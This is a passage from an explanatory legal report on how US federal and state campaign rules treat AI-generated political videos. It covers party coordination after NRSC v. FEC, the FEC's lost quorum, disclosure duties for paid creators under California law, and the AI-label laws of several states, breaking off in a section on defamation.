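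The decision does not raise the limit on what a supporter may give. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes that the limits on individual contributions to candidates and parties are unchanged, and Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination between Political Parties* adds that restrictions on other coordinated spending remain in force. The hobbyist and the studio in the examples above are in the same position as before, as are super PACs.

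If a campaign wants an AI film made and $5,000 spent promoting it, the party can now hire the studio, let the candidate's staff approve every scene and pay for the promotion, with no limit on the total. A supporter can help fund this by giving to the party, which may accept much larger donations than a candidate can. Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect this to make parties more attractive to donors, though they also expect super PACs to stay popular.

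For independent creators, the ruling may mean more paid work from parties, and it may give campaigns less reason to rely on what supporters happen to make. But an outsider's contacts with a party committee can still make its spending coordinated, because the test in section 109.21 covers parties as well as candidates. If a studio spends its own money on promotion at a party official's request, it is making a contribution to the party, and possibly to the candidate. A corporation may not make either kind of contribution.

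### The commission could not act during the midterms

The six-member FEC needs four commissioners to open an investigation, approve a penalty or issue an advisory opinion, and it has had fewer than four since May 2025. Two Republican members resigned, President Trump fired Weintraub, and a third Republican, Trey Trainor, left to run for Congress five months after the commission lost its quorum. That left two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, as Greenwood (2026) recounts in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. The commission had lost its quorum before, but never for so long.

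The staff kept publishing campaign reports and flagging missing data or excessive contributions while more than 300 enforcement matters piled up. About a third of those matters were nearing the five-year limit for civil penalties, which had also helped end the case against Correct the Record.

For AI content, the loss of advisory opinions may matter as much as the loss of enforcement. A campaign that is unsure about a rule can normally ask the FEC for a formal answer about its plan before it acts. During most of the 2026 cycle, nobody could get a formal answer on whether generation credits count as protected software, or on what a studio may give away. The proposed rule on input costs also needs four votes.

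Trump nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February 2026. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that the Senate Rules Committee advanced them along party lines on December 1, and that the full Senate was due to vote on the evening of December 7 on a package of more than 100 nominees that included both. Greenwood considered their confirmation likely. In *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a press release from the reform group Issue One, its money-in-politics director, Michael Beckel, credited the Senate with restoring the quorum. Issue One published the release before the vote, so it is not evidence of how the Senate voted.

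Confirmation would give the commission four members, two from each party. Every investigation takes four votes, so all four would have to agree to investigate a complaint about a coordinated AI video. The commission also had four members in 2019, when it split evenly over Correct the Record, and the parties have not settled what the internet exemption covers.

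## Who has to disclose that a creator was paid?

In a federal race, nobody has to tell viewers that a campaign paid a creator to post a video on the creator's own account. In a California state or local race, the creator must disclose the payment, and from January 1, 2027, the state can fine both the creator and the campaign if the notice is missing. Texas was the only other state with a similar requirement as of August 2026, according to the Associated Press article *California may fine content creators who don’t disclose they were paid*.

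These rules are separate from the contribution rules. A campaign can report all its payments to a studio and stay within every limit, and still leave the studio's audience thinking a fan made the content.

### The federal sponsor disclaimer

Section 110.11 of the FEC's regulations, *Communications; advertising; disclaimers* (eCFR), requires a political committee to put a sponsor disclaimer on all its public communications, on its websites and apps, and on mass emails of more than 500 copies. Anyone else needs one only on an electioneering communication, or on a public communication that asks for contributions or expressly urges people to elect or defeat a candidate. If a satirical film shows a senator as a pirate and never mentions voting or donations, a campaign that pays Instagram to promote it must add a disclaimer, but a supporter who does the same need not.

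The disclaimer's wording depends on who paid and whether the campaign authorized the message. If the campaign paid, the disclaimer names its committee. If a supporter paid and the campaign authorized the message, the disclaimer must state both facts. A supporter who acted alone must give their full name, along with a street address, phone number or web address, and state that no candidate authorized the message. In an online video, the disclaimer must stay on screen for at least four seconds without the viewer clicking anything.

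Whoever pays to place a political message online must put their own name on it, but nobody has to name the person who made it. If a campaign pays to promote a supporter's video, the campaign's name therefore appears on the video, and the supporter can stay anonymous.

Before the FEC's latest internet rule, *Technological Modernization* (2024), the definition of a public communication covered messages "placed for a fee" online. An advertiser could therefore argue that a video it had posted for free needed no disclaimer, even if it then paid the platform to show the video to more people. Since March 2024, a message has also counted as a public communication when someone pays a website, app or advertising platform to increase its circulation, prominence or availability.

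### Why a paid creator can stay silent

The commission left payments to creators out of the same rule. It gave the example of a committee that posts a fundraising video for free and then pays an individual to share it with that person's followers. The video is not a public communication, so it needs no disclaimer, even if the committee also pays the individual to make it. A clip needs a disclaimer if a campaign pays Instagram $1,000 to spread it, but not if the campaign pays the same amount to a creator with a large Instagram following. Creators may still choose to disclose the payment, Axios reported in *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023). The campaign does need a disclaimer if it also pays to boost the creator's post.

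The FEC reasoned that creators are talking to followers who sought them out. Two commissioners voted for the rule but rejected this reasoning in *Statement of Commissioners Ellen L. Weintraub and Shana M. Broussard* (2023). The FEC had first adopted that argument in 2006 for blogs, which readers had to go and find, but platforms now show people posts from accounts they do not follow.

In 2006 the FEC also assumed that the public would learn about such payments from committees' spending reports. But committees often pay a marketing firm and report only the firm's name. Weintraub and Broussard pointed to nearly $1.1 million that Donald Trump's political committees paid one influencer marketing firm in 2020 and 2021. The committees' reports didn't show which creators received the money.

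The rule is stricter for consumer advertising, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires creators to tell their audience when a seller has paid them to endorse a product. A creator who makes an AI clip for a toothpaste brand and another for a Senate candidate therefore has to disclose only the toothpaste brand's payment. The FTC regularly acts against unlabeled product ads, but the Federal Election Commission (FEC) oversees political videos, as Tani (2026) explained in *Senate Democrat’s new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*.

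### California's first law had almost no penalties

California passed SB 678 in 2023, and it took effect on January 1, 2024. Under the law, if a committee pays someone to post online content for or against a candidate or ballot measure, that person must include a notice with the post. The notice can state that the committee, identified by name and number, paid the author in connection with the posting. The committee must tell the creator about this duty.

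The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state's campaign regulator, then had to distinguish these posts from ordinary campaign ads, which already had their own disclosure rules. Under Regulation 18450.10, set out in the FPPC's *Advertisements by a Paid Third-Party Influencer* (2024), the creator's notice applies when the content appears to be the speaker's own opinion or message and runs on an account other than the campaign's. The commissioners worried that creators would hide the notice at the bottom of a long caption. Their lawyers, Bainbridge and Baeta-Orick, replied in *Adoption of Proposed Regulation 18450.10* (2024) that the legislature had not specified where the notice should go and that only a new statute could properly fix this.

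The regulation is hard to apply to AI films because many have no speaker. A creator who talks to the camera about a candidate is plainly giving an opinion, but a generated scene of the candidate as a superhero could be read as either the creator's fantasy or the campaign's ad. A film that a committee pays someone to post needs some disclosure either way, but the wording and placement rules depend on which reading the FPPC adopts.

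Enforcement was the larger problem. The legislature had exempted creators from administrative, civil and criminal penalties, so the FPPC could only ask a court to order a creator to add the notice. That could take months, and by then most viewers would have seen the post. Adam Silver, the FPPC's chair, said in Campaigns & Elections' *Q&A* (2026) that the FPPC could pursue a committee only for failing to tell the creator about the rule.

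### The inquiry into a Steyer video

The 2026 primary for governor of California was one of the first tests of the law. Tom Steyer, a billionaire Democrat who spent more than $215 million of his own money and lost, had a campaign that paid creators to post about him. It paid Isaiah Washington (@zaydante) $10,000 for a video that did not mention the payment. Two women who posted in support of Steyer's rival Xavier Becerra, and who said they were not paid, filed a complaint, and the FPPC opened an investigation, according to LAist's *Can you trust that post about Tom Steyer?* (2026).

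Steyer's spokesperson called the complaint baseless. He said the campaign had met its legal duty because its contracts with outside content firms required creators to disclose the payments, and that it did not review posts in advance. He may well have been right about the legal duty, because SB 678 mainly required the committee to tell creators about the disclosure rule. Washington had already deleted the video, so a court order to add a notice would have achieved little. The Associated Press reported that by August the FPPC was investigating several other posts.

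Steyer's campaign also paid more than $870,000 to an agency that recruited creators to post daily videos. The agency's listing first offered $10 a video. A later version offered $1,000 a month and added a sentence about disclosure. One recruit, Jaz Roche, whose website places her in Pennsylvania, posted as a "so-cal girlypop" who had not expected to like a billionaire. She and several others added disclosure notices after the complaint.

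Roche's Steyer videos also cast doubt on the FEC's reasoning about followers. LAist found that they ran on accounts with fewer than two dozen followers and got as many as 1,100 views each. Nearly everyone who saw the most popular video must not have been following her.

### AB 1130 makes the creator and the committee share the fine

Assemblymember Marc Berman responded with AB 1130. The bill began in 2025 as a plan to recruit dental students, but legislators replaced its whole text in June 2026, as the marked-up version in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1130* (2026) shows. It passed the Assembly 79–0 and the Senate 40–0, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 19 as Chapter 335 of the Statutes of 2026.

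California's new penalties take effect on January 1, 2027, too late for the November 2026 election. The act has no urgency clause or start date of its own, and *Legislative Update* (Nakano, 2026), prepared for the FPPC, lists January 1 as the day the year's statutes take effect. *California will fine paid political posts $5,000* (Stan, 2026) incorrectly describes the fine as already in force. The penalties probably don't apply to Washington's video either, because the legislature had exempted such posts from penalties when he made it, and the new act has no retroactive clause.

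AB 1130 removes the exemption. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1130* (2026), makes the creator and the committee "jointly and severally liable" for civil and administrative penalties, so the state can collect the full amount from either of them, but not twice.

Suppose a committee pays a creator $1,000 for three posts, the creator omits the notice from all of them, and the FPPC imposes the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $15,000 in total. The FPPC could collect all of it from either the committee or the creator, or split it, for example by collecting $12,000 from one and $3,000 from the other. If the creator has no money, the committee owes the whole $15,000. It could then try to recover some of that from the creator under their contract, since the act does not settle how they should divide the cost.

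Steyer's defense would therefore be much weaker for a post made in 2027. A contract that requires disclosure may help the committee get its money back from the creator, but the committee is still liable for the fine. A campaign that chooses not to check the content it buys takes a financial risk, as does the creator, who could owe $5,000 over a $10 video.

The committee must still tell the creator about the notice, and must now add that omitting it may bring penalties. If the committee has to include the payment in its campaign report, it must also state there that the money was for a paid third-party post. Silver said that creators often use names that reporters and campaign professionals do not recognize, and that the statement will help the FPPC check whether their posts carried a notice. A violation can lead to a misdemeanor case, and Stan cited a New York Times reporter who wrote that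 a willful violation could mean up to a year in prison. Joint liability does not extend to criminal penalties.

The act still leaves unclear whether some payments must be disclosed. It covers a committee that pays someone "to post content," so a studio that sells a campaign a film and later uploads it to its own account as a work sample could argue that the campaign bought only the film. Creators who work through an agency might argue that the agency paid them, though accepting that would defeat much of the law's purpose. Payments from X's revenue sharing, like those Charlie Curran earned, do not trigger the notice because X is not a committee. The FPPC expects to hire only one person to enforce the act, at a first-year cost of $258,413.

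The act also does not cover federal campaigns, so a Californian paid by a House candidate to post does not have to include the state's notice or a federal one.

### Paid clips and simulated trends

LAist reported that Spencer Pratt was offering money on gig platforms to clippers who made short videos featuring his soundbites for his mayoral campaign.

Regulation 18450.10 does not clearly cover such clips. The words in a clip are the candidate's, but a stranger who posts it appears to be recommending it. If the FPPC treats the clip as the stranger's message, the stranger has to include the creator's notice. If it treats the clip as the campaign's message, the rules for ordinary campaign ads apply.

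Silver told Campaigns & Elections that he saw nothing necessarily wrong with clipping, but he was worried about "trend simulation," in which someone pays agencies to put out thousands of clips at once without disclosing the payment. The platform's ranking software then treats the clips as a spontaneous trend and shows them to more people, so the campaign gets wide distribution but pays only for the first batch. Silver called this deceptive because it makes people think that others support the candidate. He said he wasn't aware that the FPPC had come across it, though it had become almost ubiquitous in entertainment.

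Disclosure helps only in part. Viewers would learn from a notice on each clip that someone had paid for it, but not that the same buyer had paid for thousands of others. AI also makes buying clips at this scale cheaper, since one person can generate many versions of a scene that would otherwise need many editors.

### Unpaid for the first video, paid for the next

A campaign often discovers a creator through a video it did not buy. If a creator posts a video in March, millions of people watch it, and the campaign pays the creator for another in April, California requires a notice on the April video but generally not on the March one, because nobody had paid for the March video when it went up. The rule covers only content that a committee has paid the creator to post, and the creator must include the notice "concurrently," meaning when the post goes up.

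The March video would need a notice if the campaign had promised in advance to pay for it, or if the creator uploaded it again as part of the April deal. A reward is harder to classify. If the campaign sends $2,000 in thanks a week after an unpaid video spreads, it did not pay the creator to post it, and no one could have disclosed the payment when the video was posted. But if the campaign regularly rewards successful videos and creators know this, the reward looks like delayed payment for the work. Investigators would have to compare the dates of the messages, payments and uploads.

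| What happens | Notice in a federal race | Notice in a California state or local race |
|---|---|---|
| The creator posts a first video without pay | None | None |
| The campaign reposts it without paying anyone | None | None about the creator |
| The campaign pays the platform to promote it | The campaign's sponsor disclaimer | The campaign's own ad disclosure |
| The campaign pays the creator to post a second video on the creator's account | None | The creator's notice, on the second video only |
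| The creator uploads the first video again under the paid deal | None | The creator's notice, on the new upload |
| The campaign buys a video and posts it on its own account | None, unless it pays to promote the post | The campaign's own ad disclosure, with nothing about the creator's pay |

California exempts a committee's employees from its disclosure rule when they post on their own accounts and staff time is the only cost, unless posting there is their main job. Jordan Gonzalez began posting videos for Becerra in March 2026, a month before the campaign hired him as a full-time social media strategist. He later added notices to his posts out of what he called "extreme caution." The rule did not cover the videos he posted before he was hired. If he mostly ran the campaign's accounts after that, he probably did not need notices on his later personal posts either.

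His caution still makes sense. A viewer who finds an old video after the creator has joined the campaign will probably take it as an independent opinion. It was one when he made it, but he now has a reason to leave it up. The law does not require him to disclose that reason, but stating his hiring date in his profile would do so without suggesting that the campaign had paid for the old posts.

### The campaigns' case for volunteers

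Becerra's campaign said it had never paid a creator for a post. Its digital strategist, Alf Lamont, described the unpaid creators it wanted as a mix of volunteer and reporter, and told LAist that paid campaigns "don't carry the kind of punch that organizing does." He argued that a volunteer probably believes in the candidate, and that viewers see no "paid by" line to make them doubt it. Serabeth Mullaney, a San Francisco creator who turned down the Steyer work, indirectly supported this view when she said that people who needed the money would post the videos whether or not they believed in him.

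Lamont had an obvious interest in the argument, and he offered no evidence that volunteers persuade more voters. Steyer answered that creators deserve pay for their work. When Antonio Villaraigosa's campaign for governor asked Gonzalez and another creator for unpaid videos, their agents quoted prices of $7,000 to $16,500. A campaign that gets the same videos from volunteers saves that money, avoids the notice and, from 2027, will avoid the risk of fines. Volunteers may still hope for access to the candidate, a larger audience or a job, and they don't have to disclose this.

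### The PAID Act

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers (PAID) Act in July 2026. It would amend the Federal Election Campaign Act to require creators' video and audio posts to disclose when a political committee paid for them. Representative Mark Takano introduced a House version earlier that year, and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has a separate bill on paid political speech, Tani reported.

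The Senate had not voted on Schiff's bill when the Associated Press reported on it in August. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Schiff would then have to reintroduce it. Some outside groups have asked the FEC to write its own rule instead, which would take four votes.

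## Does a campaign that shares an AI video have to label it?

The answer depends on the state, and often on whether its law applies to people who create a video or people who distribute it. A campaign that reposts a supporter's video distributes it but does not create it, so the first kind of law does not cover the campaign and the second does. Other laws apply based on who sponsored or paid for the video.

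Congress has not required AI labels on campaign ads, so the rules come from the states. More than 30 states had some law on AI in political advertising by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Alongside the PAID Act, Senator Schiff introduced a federal bill to restrict AI ads, partly in reaction to Spencer Pratt's campaign in Los Angeles, Semafor reported.

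The table compares five laws. The first four rows are based on the California Legislature's *Government Code section 84514*, the Florida Legislature's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2024), the Arizona Legislature's *Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions* and the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*. The last row covers AB 972, an older California law that applies to anyone who distributes deceptive media.

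| Law | Who has the duty | When | Exemptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 84514 | A committee that "creates, originally publishes, or originally distributes" the ad | All year | Minor edits; obvious cartoons, under a 2026 regulation | Court order or fines; not a misdemeanor |
| Florida, section 106.145 | Whoever the ad's other notices name as paying for, sponsoring or approving it | All year | None listed | First-degree misdemeanor, plus civil penalties |
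| Arizona, section 16-1024 | A "creator" who creates and distributes a deepfake of a candidate | 90 days before the election | Satire, parody, online services | $10 a day, rising to $25 |
| Texas, section 255.004 | Anyone who creates a deepfake video and causes its publication | 30 days before the election | None listed | Class A misdemeanor |
| California, AB 972 | Any person or committee that distributes deceptive media about a candidate | 60 days before the election | Satire and parody, among others | Lawsuit by the candidate shown |

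The Texas law is a ban, so a label does not automatically make a video legal there, but it would make it harder to prove that the creator meant to deceive.

### California: who published it first?

California's AB 2355, passed in 2024, requires the committees it covers to label AI ads with the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" (Government Code section 84514). Only those committees have to add the label, but a supporter who raises or spends enough money on an election can become a committee.

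The word "originally" decides most repost cases. If a filmmaker posts a video on Monday and a campaign reposts it on Tuesday, the filmmaker published it first and the campaign only passed it on. An opponent could argue that the campaign "originally distributes" the video to its own followers, many of whom had not seen it. But under that reading, almost every account's first post of anything would be original, and the word would exclude very little. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2355* (2024) lends the opponent some support by summarizing the bill as covering committees that "create, publish, or distribute" AI ads, but leaving "originally" out of a summary does not remove it from the statute.

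*Don't California My Arizona* (National Law Review, 2026) concluded that the law did not apply to the Pratt videos because individuals, not committees, had created them. That is only part of the reason, because a committee has to label something an individual made if the committee is the first to publish it.

### Which videos need the label

Section 84514 covers media that AI created entirely and that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be authentic." It also covers real media that AI changed so much that a reasonable person would understand it in a fundamentally different way. Cropping, resizing and color edits do not count.

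The FPPC had received complaints about unlabeled ads with AI-altered images, according to *Prenotice Discussion, Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401* (Bainbridge and Norton, 2026). The FPPC's lawyers thought the wording needed explaining. The commissioners voted 4–0 to adopt Regulation 18450.12 on August 20, 2026, too late for the June primary.

Under the regulation, which the FPPC published as *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* (2026), media meets the statute's test in any of three situations:

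- It shows an identifiable person saying or doing something that the person never said or did.
- It realistically shows something that did not exist, occur or look that way.
- It presents an identifiable person's appearance or voice in a materially different way from the unaltered media.

A committee does not need a label solely because an ad contains an obvious animation or cartoon. But if AI produced a realistic image, editing it afterward with ordinary software does not remove the duty to label the ad.

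Staff lawyer Zachary Norton illustrated the rule with invented ads in *Regulation 18450.12. Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* and discussed others at the hearing.

| Staff example | Label needed? |
|---|---|
| AI slightly changes a candidate's smile | No |
| AI changes the signs that supporters hold in a photograph of a real rally | Yes |
| An AI copy of a candidate's voice admits to voting for five tax increases, which the candidate never said | Yes |
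| An AI picture of the State Capitol or a generic classroom illustrates an ad | Not by itself |
| An AI picture shows the Capitol on fire as if it were really burning | Yes |
| An AI voice that no listener could identify narrates an ad | Not by itself |

Context can change these answers. An ad might need a label if it alters a smile into rage or terror, or if it presents an unknown voice as a local business owner's. According to the FPPC's *Minutes of Hearing, Public Session* (2026), its chair, Silver, said the test is whether the ad as a whole would mislead a reasonable person about the media's authenticity, whatever the committee intended.

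The regulation and Silver's explanation of it are in tension over the Batman film of Pratt. The film shows Karen Bass, an identifiable person, doing things she never did, so it literally meets the first condition. Its faces are photographic, so it is not obviously a cartoon either. But few viewers would believe they were watching the real mayor in the Joker's makeup, so on Silver's reading the film would need no label even if the campaign had made it.

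Whether a campaign must label a video it reposts therefore matters most for realistic clips. One of Charlie Curran's videos shows an AI-generated Bass walking past fires and a homeless encampment while she talks about her accomplishments. Matt Lesenyie, a political scientist at California State University, Long Beach, told the Miami Herald that it was "shot like a satire." It still resembles a real campaign ad more than a superhero film does, and a viewer who saw only a few seconds might be fooled.

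The commissioners also amended the record-keeping rules. A committee must keep a complete copy of every ad, along with any authentic photograph, video or recording that was put into the AI system to make it. It must keep this source material in its original format, including the metadata. A campaign that receives a finished file from a supporter usually doesn't have the source material. If it asks for it, it will probably also learn how the supporter made the video.

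### A repost and an emailed file

Suppose a supporter makes a realistic AI video of a California mayor insulting bus drivers and posts it publicly. If the challenger's committee reposts it, section 84514 does not require a label, because the committee did not create the video and the supporter had already published it.

If the supporter instead emails the file and a staff member uploads it to the campaign's account, the committee "originally publishes" the video and must label it, even though it had no part in making it. Voters see the same video on the same account either way, but the law requires the label only on the emailed version. The Fort Bend County campaign's explanation of its own video would fit this pattern, but Texas law governs that case.

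If nobody paid to place the emailed video, the committee could also argue that its upload was an ordinary post and not an ad. Bainbridge and Norton (2026) described the law as covering "only" paid political advertisements in their August memo to the commissioners, *Adoption of Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401*. But the committee may be paying the staff who choose and upload its posts, and section 84514 applies to publishing an ad, with no mention of buying space for it. The regulation does not settle whether a post like this counts as an ad.

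The same argument could work against a committee that pays to promote a repost. If the supporter's free video was not an advertisement, the committee is arguably the first to publish it as one, and would then have to label it.

A campaign that receives a video by email could also ask the supporter to post it first from a small account, then share that post soon after so that it counts as a repost. Investigators might treat the supporter as acting for the campaign and the campaign as the real first publisher, but they would need the messages between the two to show this.

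As far as is publicly known, Pratt's videos were reposts. But CBS News reported that Curran had not publicly said who paid for one of them. If a committee paid him to make it, that committee might count as its creator and would have had to label the video if it was deceptive enough to require a label.

### The loophole Carrillo wants to close

Carrillo, who calls the reading that spares reposts a loophole, told the Miami Herald that the law "just requires a disclaimer."

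The first draft of AB 2355 already left a gap for reposts, because it applied only to anyone who "creates, originally publishes, or originally distributes" an AI ad. It differed from the final law mainly in covering any "person, political committee, or other entity," as the California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 2355* (2024) shows. If Curran's videos had counted as political ads under that draft, he would have had to label them himself, and every repost would have carried the labels. Lawmakers then limited the bill to committees. Now neither a creator who is not a committee nor a committee that only reposts someone else's ad has to label it.

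Lawmakers could close the gap by putting the duty back on individuals or by deleting "originally," so that a committee has to label whatever it distributes. Veteran Sacramento lobbyist Chris Micheli told the Miami Herald that regulating an individual's speech is harder than regulating a candidate's or campaign's. Deleting the word would avoid most of that problem, because hobbyists would still have no duty. Lawmakers would also have to specify where the label goes, because a campaign that reposts a video cannot edit it but can usually add a caption.

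### Florida: an ad without an obvious owner

Florida requires a label on a political ad, no matter who made or shared it, if the ad contains content made with generative AI, appears to show a real person doing something that never happened, and includes content created "with intent to injure a candidate" or to deceive voters about a ballot issue. On a video, the label must stay readable throughout and take up at least 4 percent of the picture's height.

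The Collins campaign told Action News Jax that it was only resharing outside content, as it would favorable news. That defense does not fit the statute very well, because Section 106.145 has no exemption for content that someone else made, or for news or satire. The intent that matters is the creator's, so a campaign with no bad intent could still share a video that needs a label. The War Room video shows Donalds having guards drag a man away, which never happened, and it is easy to infer that its maker wanted to hurt his candidacy.

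The campaign had stronger arguments than the one it gave. Florida's election law defines a political advertisement as paid expression, and the reporting doesn't show that anyone paid to place the post. The criminal penalty also applies only to a person identified in another required notice as paying for, sponsoring or approving the ad, so if a post identifies no such person, there may be nobody to prosecute.

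On that reading, a campaign that omits both its sponsor disclaimer and its AI label would be harder to punish than one that omits only the label. A court might avoid this result by applying the penalty to anyone a proper sponsor disclaimer would have named. But courts are usually cautious about stretching criminal statutes, and a first-degree misdemeanor in Florida carries up to a year in jail.

Anyone may file a complaint with the Florida Elections Commission, and the statute provides for an expedited hearing. Matthew Corrigan, a political scientist at Jacksonville University, told Action News Jax that the law was too new and untested to say whether the campaign should have used the label.

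Florida's rule also doesn't cover fake videos that flatter a candidate. A realistic video of Collins rescuing a family from a flood that never happened would need no label unless its maker meant to injure another candidate.

### Arizona and Texas: the maker carries the risk

Arizona's law applies only to a "creator," meaning someone who uses AI or other digital technology to generate synthetic media. It covers creators who both make and distribute a deepfake of a candidate on the ballot, knowing it to be deceptive. A campaign that reposts the video has not generated anything, so the law does not require it to add a label. Even a campaign that ordered the video could argue that the studio was its creator. An earlier Senate text also prohibited sponsoring such a video, but the law does not mention sponsoring.

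Arizona's penalty is $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that, according to the National Law Review article. A creator who left an unlabeled deepfake online for the last 20 days before an election would owe $275. That might persuade a hobbyist to add a label, but it is unlikely to worry a well-funded outside group.

Texas makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Daniel Wong's campaign posted its video within that window, 11 days before the November 3 election. But the campaign says a supporter made the video and sent it in. If so, the campaign did not create it, and only the supporter could have both created the video and caused its publication, by giving it to a campaign that would publish it.

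The law would therefore put all the risk on the person with less control over the final post. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the supporter meant to deceive and that the video showed a real person doing something that did not happen. The campaign said that the people shown were real supporters who had consented, and the reporting contains no evidence that the supporter meant to deceive anyone.

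Another part of the same Texas section does apply to campaigns that share videos. It makes it a crime to knowingly misrepresent the source of a campaign communication with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. This covers what the campaign writes about a video as well as the video itself. A campaign that credited a clip to grateful residents, knowing that a consultant had made it, could break this rule even though it didn't make the clip.

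A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature would have extended the deepfake ban to people who cause someone else to create a video and removed the 30-day window. The current code still has the old wording.

### Laws that reach people who distribute

California's AB 972 does not contain the word "originally." As the Miami Herald described it, the law bars a person or committee from distributing materially deceptive media about a candidate within 60 days of an election, unless the media is labeled as manipulated. The ban applies only if the distributor acts with actual malice, meaning they know the content is false or recklessly disregard whether it is, and intends to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters.

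A repost is a form of distribution, so AB 972 can apply where section 84514 does not. Pratt shared many of the videos within 60 days of the primary. He would still have had strong defenses. The law exempts satire and parody, and it requires actual malice, which carelessness alone does not establish. Pratt suggested that he did not necessarily look closely at every clip. The malice requirement gives candidates an unfortunate incentive not to check videos, because learning that one is fake leaves them more exposed to liability.

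New Mexico's label law covers anyone who "creates, produces or purchases" an ad containing deceptive AI media. It applies all year and has no real exemption for satire. Fines can reach $1,000 per violation and $20,000 in total. The satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged the law in federal court on August 11, 2026, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the law as reaching "those who post or repost."

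Reposting is not one of the three verbs in that duty, so the description goes further than the plain text. The Bee's argument rests on the definition of deceptive media, which covers an image that "was published, disseminated, distributed or displayed" to the public without the consent of the person shown. Lawmakers did not specify who must publish the image. If a creator showed a clip privately to friends and a campaign then published it, the creator could therefore owe the fine.

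### No ruling on a repost

No court or regulator appears to have decided whether a campaign must label an AI video that it reposts. The New Mexico State Ethics Commission came closest with *Resolution No. 2026-12* (2026), adopted ten days after the Bee sued. The commission promised not to enforce the label requirement for an ad unless someone has made a campaign, coordinated or independent expenditure on it. The statute requires a label only once a person's spending on such ads passes $1,000 in an election cycle.

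The resolution protects a supporter who spends nothing, and probably a campaign that reposts for free. But the commissioners did not mention reposts, and a campaign that pays staff to run its accounts cannot be sure its posts involve no expenditure. The resolution also does not cover New Mexico's separate ban on distributing deceptive media.

Regulators elsewhere have dealt with material that candidates and committees published as their own. In July, OPB (2026) reported on two state investigations in Oregon. One concerned videos by a former candidate named Lockwood, who could be fined up to $10,000 and called the complaint frivolous censorship. The other concerned a candidate for the Deschutes County Commission who may have used AI-generated images of herself.

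Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices concluded in August that a committee's AI mailers were satire and announced that three complaints would be dismissed, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented the committee.

California's regulators had an obvious local example in the Pratt videos. But when FPPC lawyers consulted the ethics commissions of Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego, commission staff generally reported no specific problems with AI labels so far. This is consistent with the statute, which does not treat a repost as a violation, but it could also mean that few people had complained to the commissions.

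### Should the sharer have a duty?

A campaign chooses which of its supporters' videos to share and often gives them a much larger audience. It has staff who can check a video, and regulators know where to find it, while an anonymous creator may be hard to trace. An exemption for reposts also rewards a campaign for relying on outsiders, because the campaign can share a realistic fake without a label if a supporter posted it first, but must label the same video if its own staff made it.

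The main objection is that a duty to label would discourage legitimate speech. The Bee argues that an AI label spoils the joke, and it refuses to publish its satire with one. One of its videos shows an AI-generated New Mexico Supreme Court justice announcing a ruling against any amendment "that lets people do things." The face looks real but the words are absurd, so a nervous campaign employee might not know whether the clip needs a label.

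The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a related concern about another California bill in 2024. It argued that people who republish an item deserve full First Amendment protection if they had no connection to making it, California Insider reported.

A duty that applies only to committees would answer much of this objection, because the Bee and ordinary supporters could go on posting without labels. But a campaign that fears a fine may still stop sharing supporters' satire, and the supporters would lose that audience. It would help to exempt content that no reasonable viewer would believe, although the justice's video shows that it is not always clear which content qualifies. Courts may or may not uphold such a duty.

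Campaigns may also not know where a video came from or how it was made. The creator may have removed the provenance data, and a good fake can fool campaign staff. This is a good reason not to punish every mistake, but a weaker reason to have no duty at all. Wong's campaign could have noticed the misspelling on a hat in its video, and a campaign that receives a file from a supporter can ask how it was made.

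A law could require a campaign to label an AI video once it knows, or someone has told it, that the video is synthetic. Texas already has a similar rule for sponsor notices on political ads. A person may not keep using an ad that they know lacks the required notice, and the law presumes that they know once the state's ethics regulator tells them in writing. Someone who learns that campaign signs lack the notice does not commit a continuing violation if they make a good-faith effort to remove or correct them. The weakness of such a rule for AI videos is that a clip can reach most of its audience before anyone complains.

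Finally, too many labels could make people ignore them. Bainbridge and Norton warned that if committees labeled every trivial edit, the warning would become "inconsequential." California addresses this concern by requiring labels only on realistic, misleading content. The communication scholar Joshua Scacco told WUFT that Florida's label gives only an illusion of transparency because it does not show which parts of an ad are AI. A label that described what was invented would address his concern.

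Sharing makes excessive labeling more likely because a campaign, unlike the creator, often has to guess which tools were used. To be safe, it might put an AI label on a genuine recording that a supporter sent in, and voters would then doubt something that really happened. A campaign could avoid some of these mistakes by asking the creator before it posts. If it cannot reach the creator, it could say that it does not know how the video was made, which would be more honest than adding an AI label or saying nothing.

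## Can the person depicted sue the creator or the campaign?

Anyone can sue over a fake video of themselves, but a candidate will usually struggle to win. A campaign that only shared the video is also harder to hold liable than the person who made it. The main claim is defamation, which covers false statements of fact but not obvious satire. A candidate must also prove that the defendant knew the video was false or seriously doubted that it was true. Some states have added claims specifically for deepfakes. State law governs almost all of these disputes, even in races for Congress, because federal campaign-finance law gives candidates no right to sue over a false portrayal.

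Suppose a supporter generates and posts a realistic clip of a county commissioner telling a contractor to leave the cash in the car. The conversation never happened. The campaign of the commissioner's opponent reposts the clip without asking where it came from.

### Defamation and the rule on repetition

To win a defamation case, the commissioner must show that the clip makes a false statement of fact about her, that it harms her reputation, that the defendant communicated it to someone else, and that the defendant was at fault.

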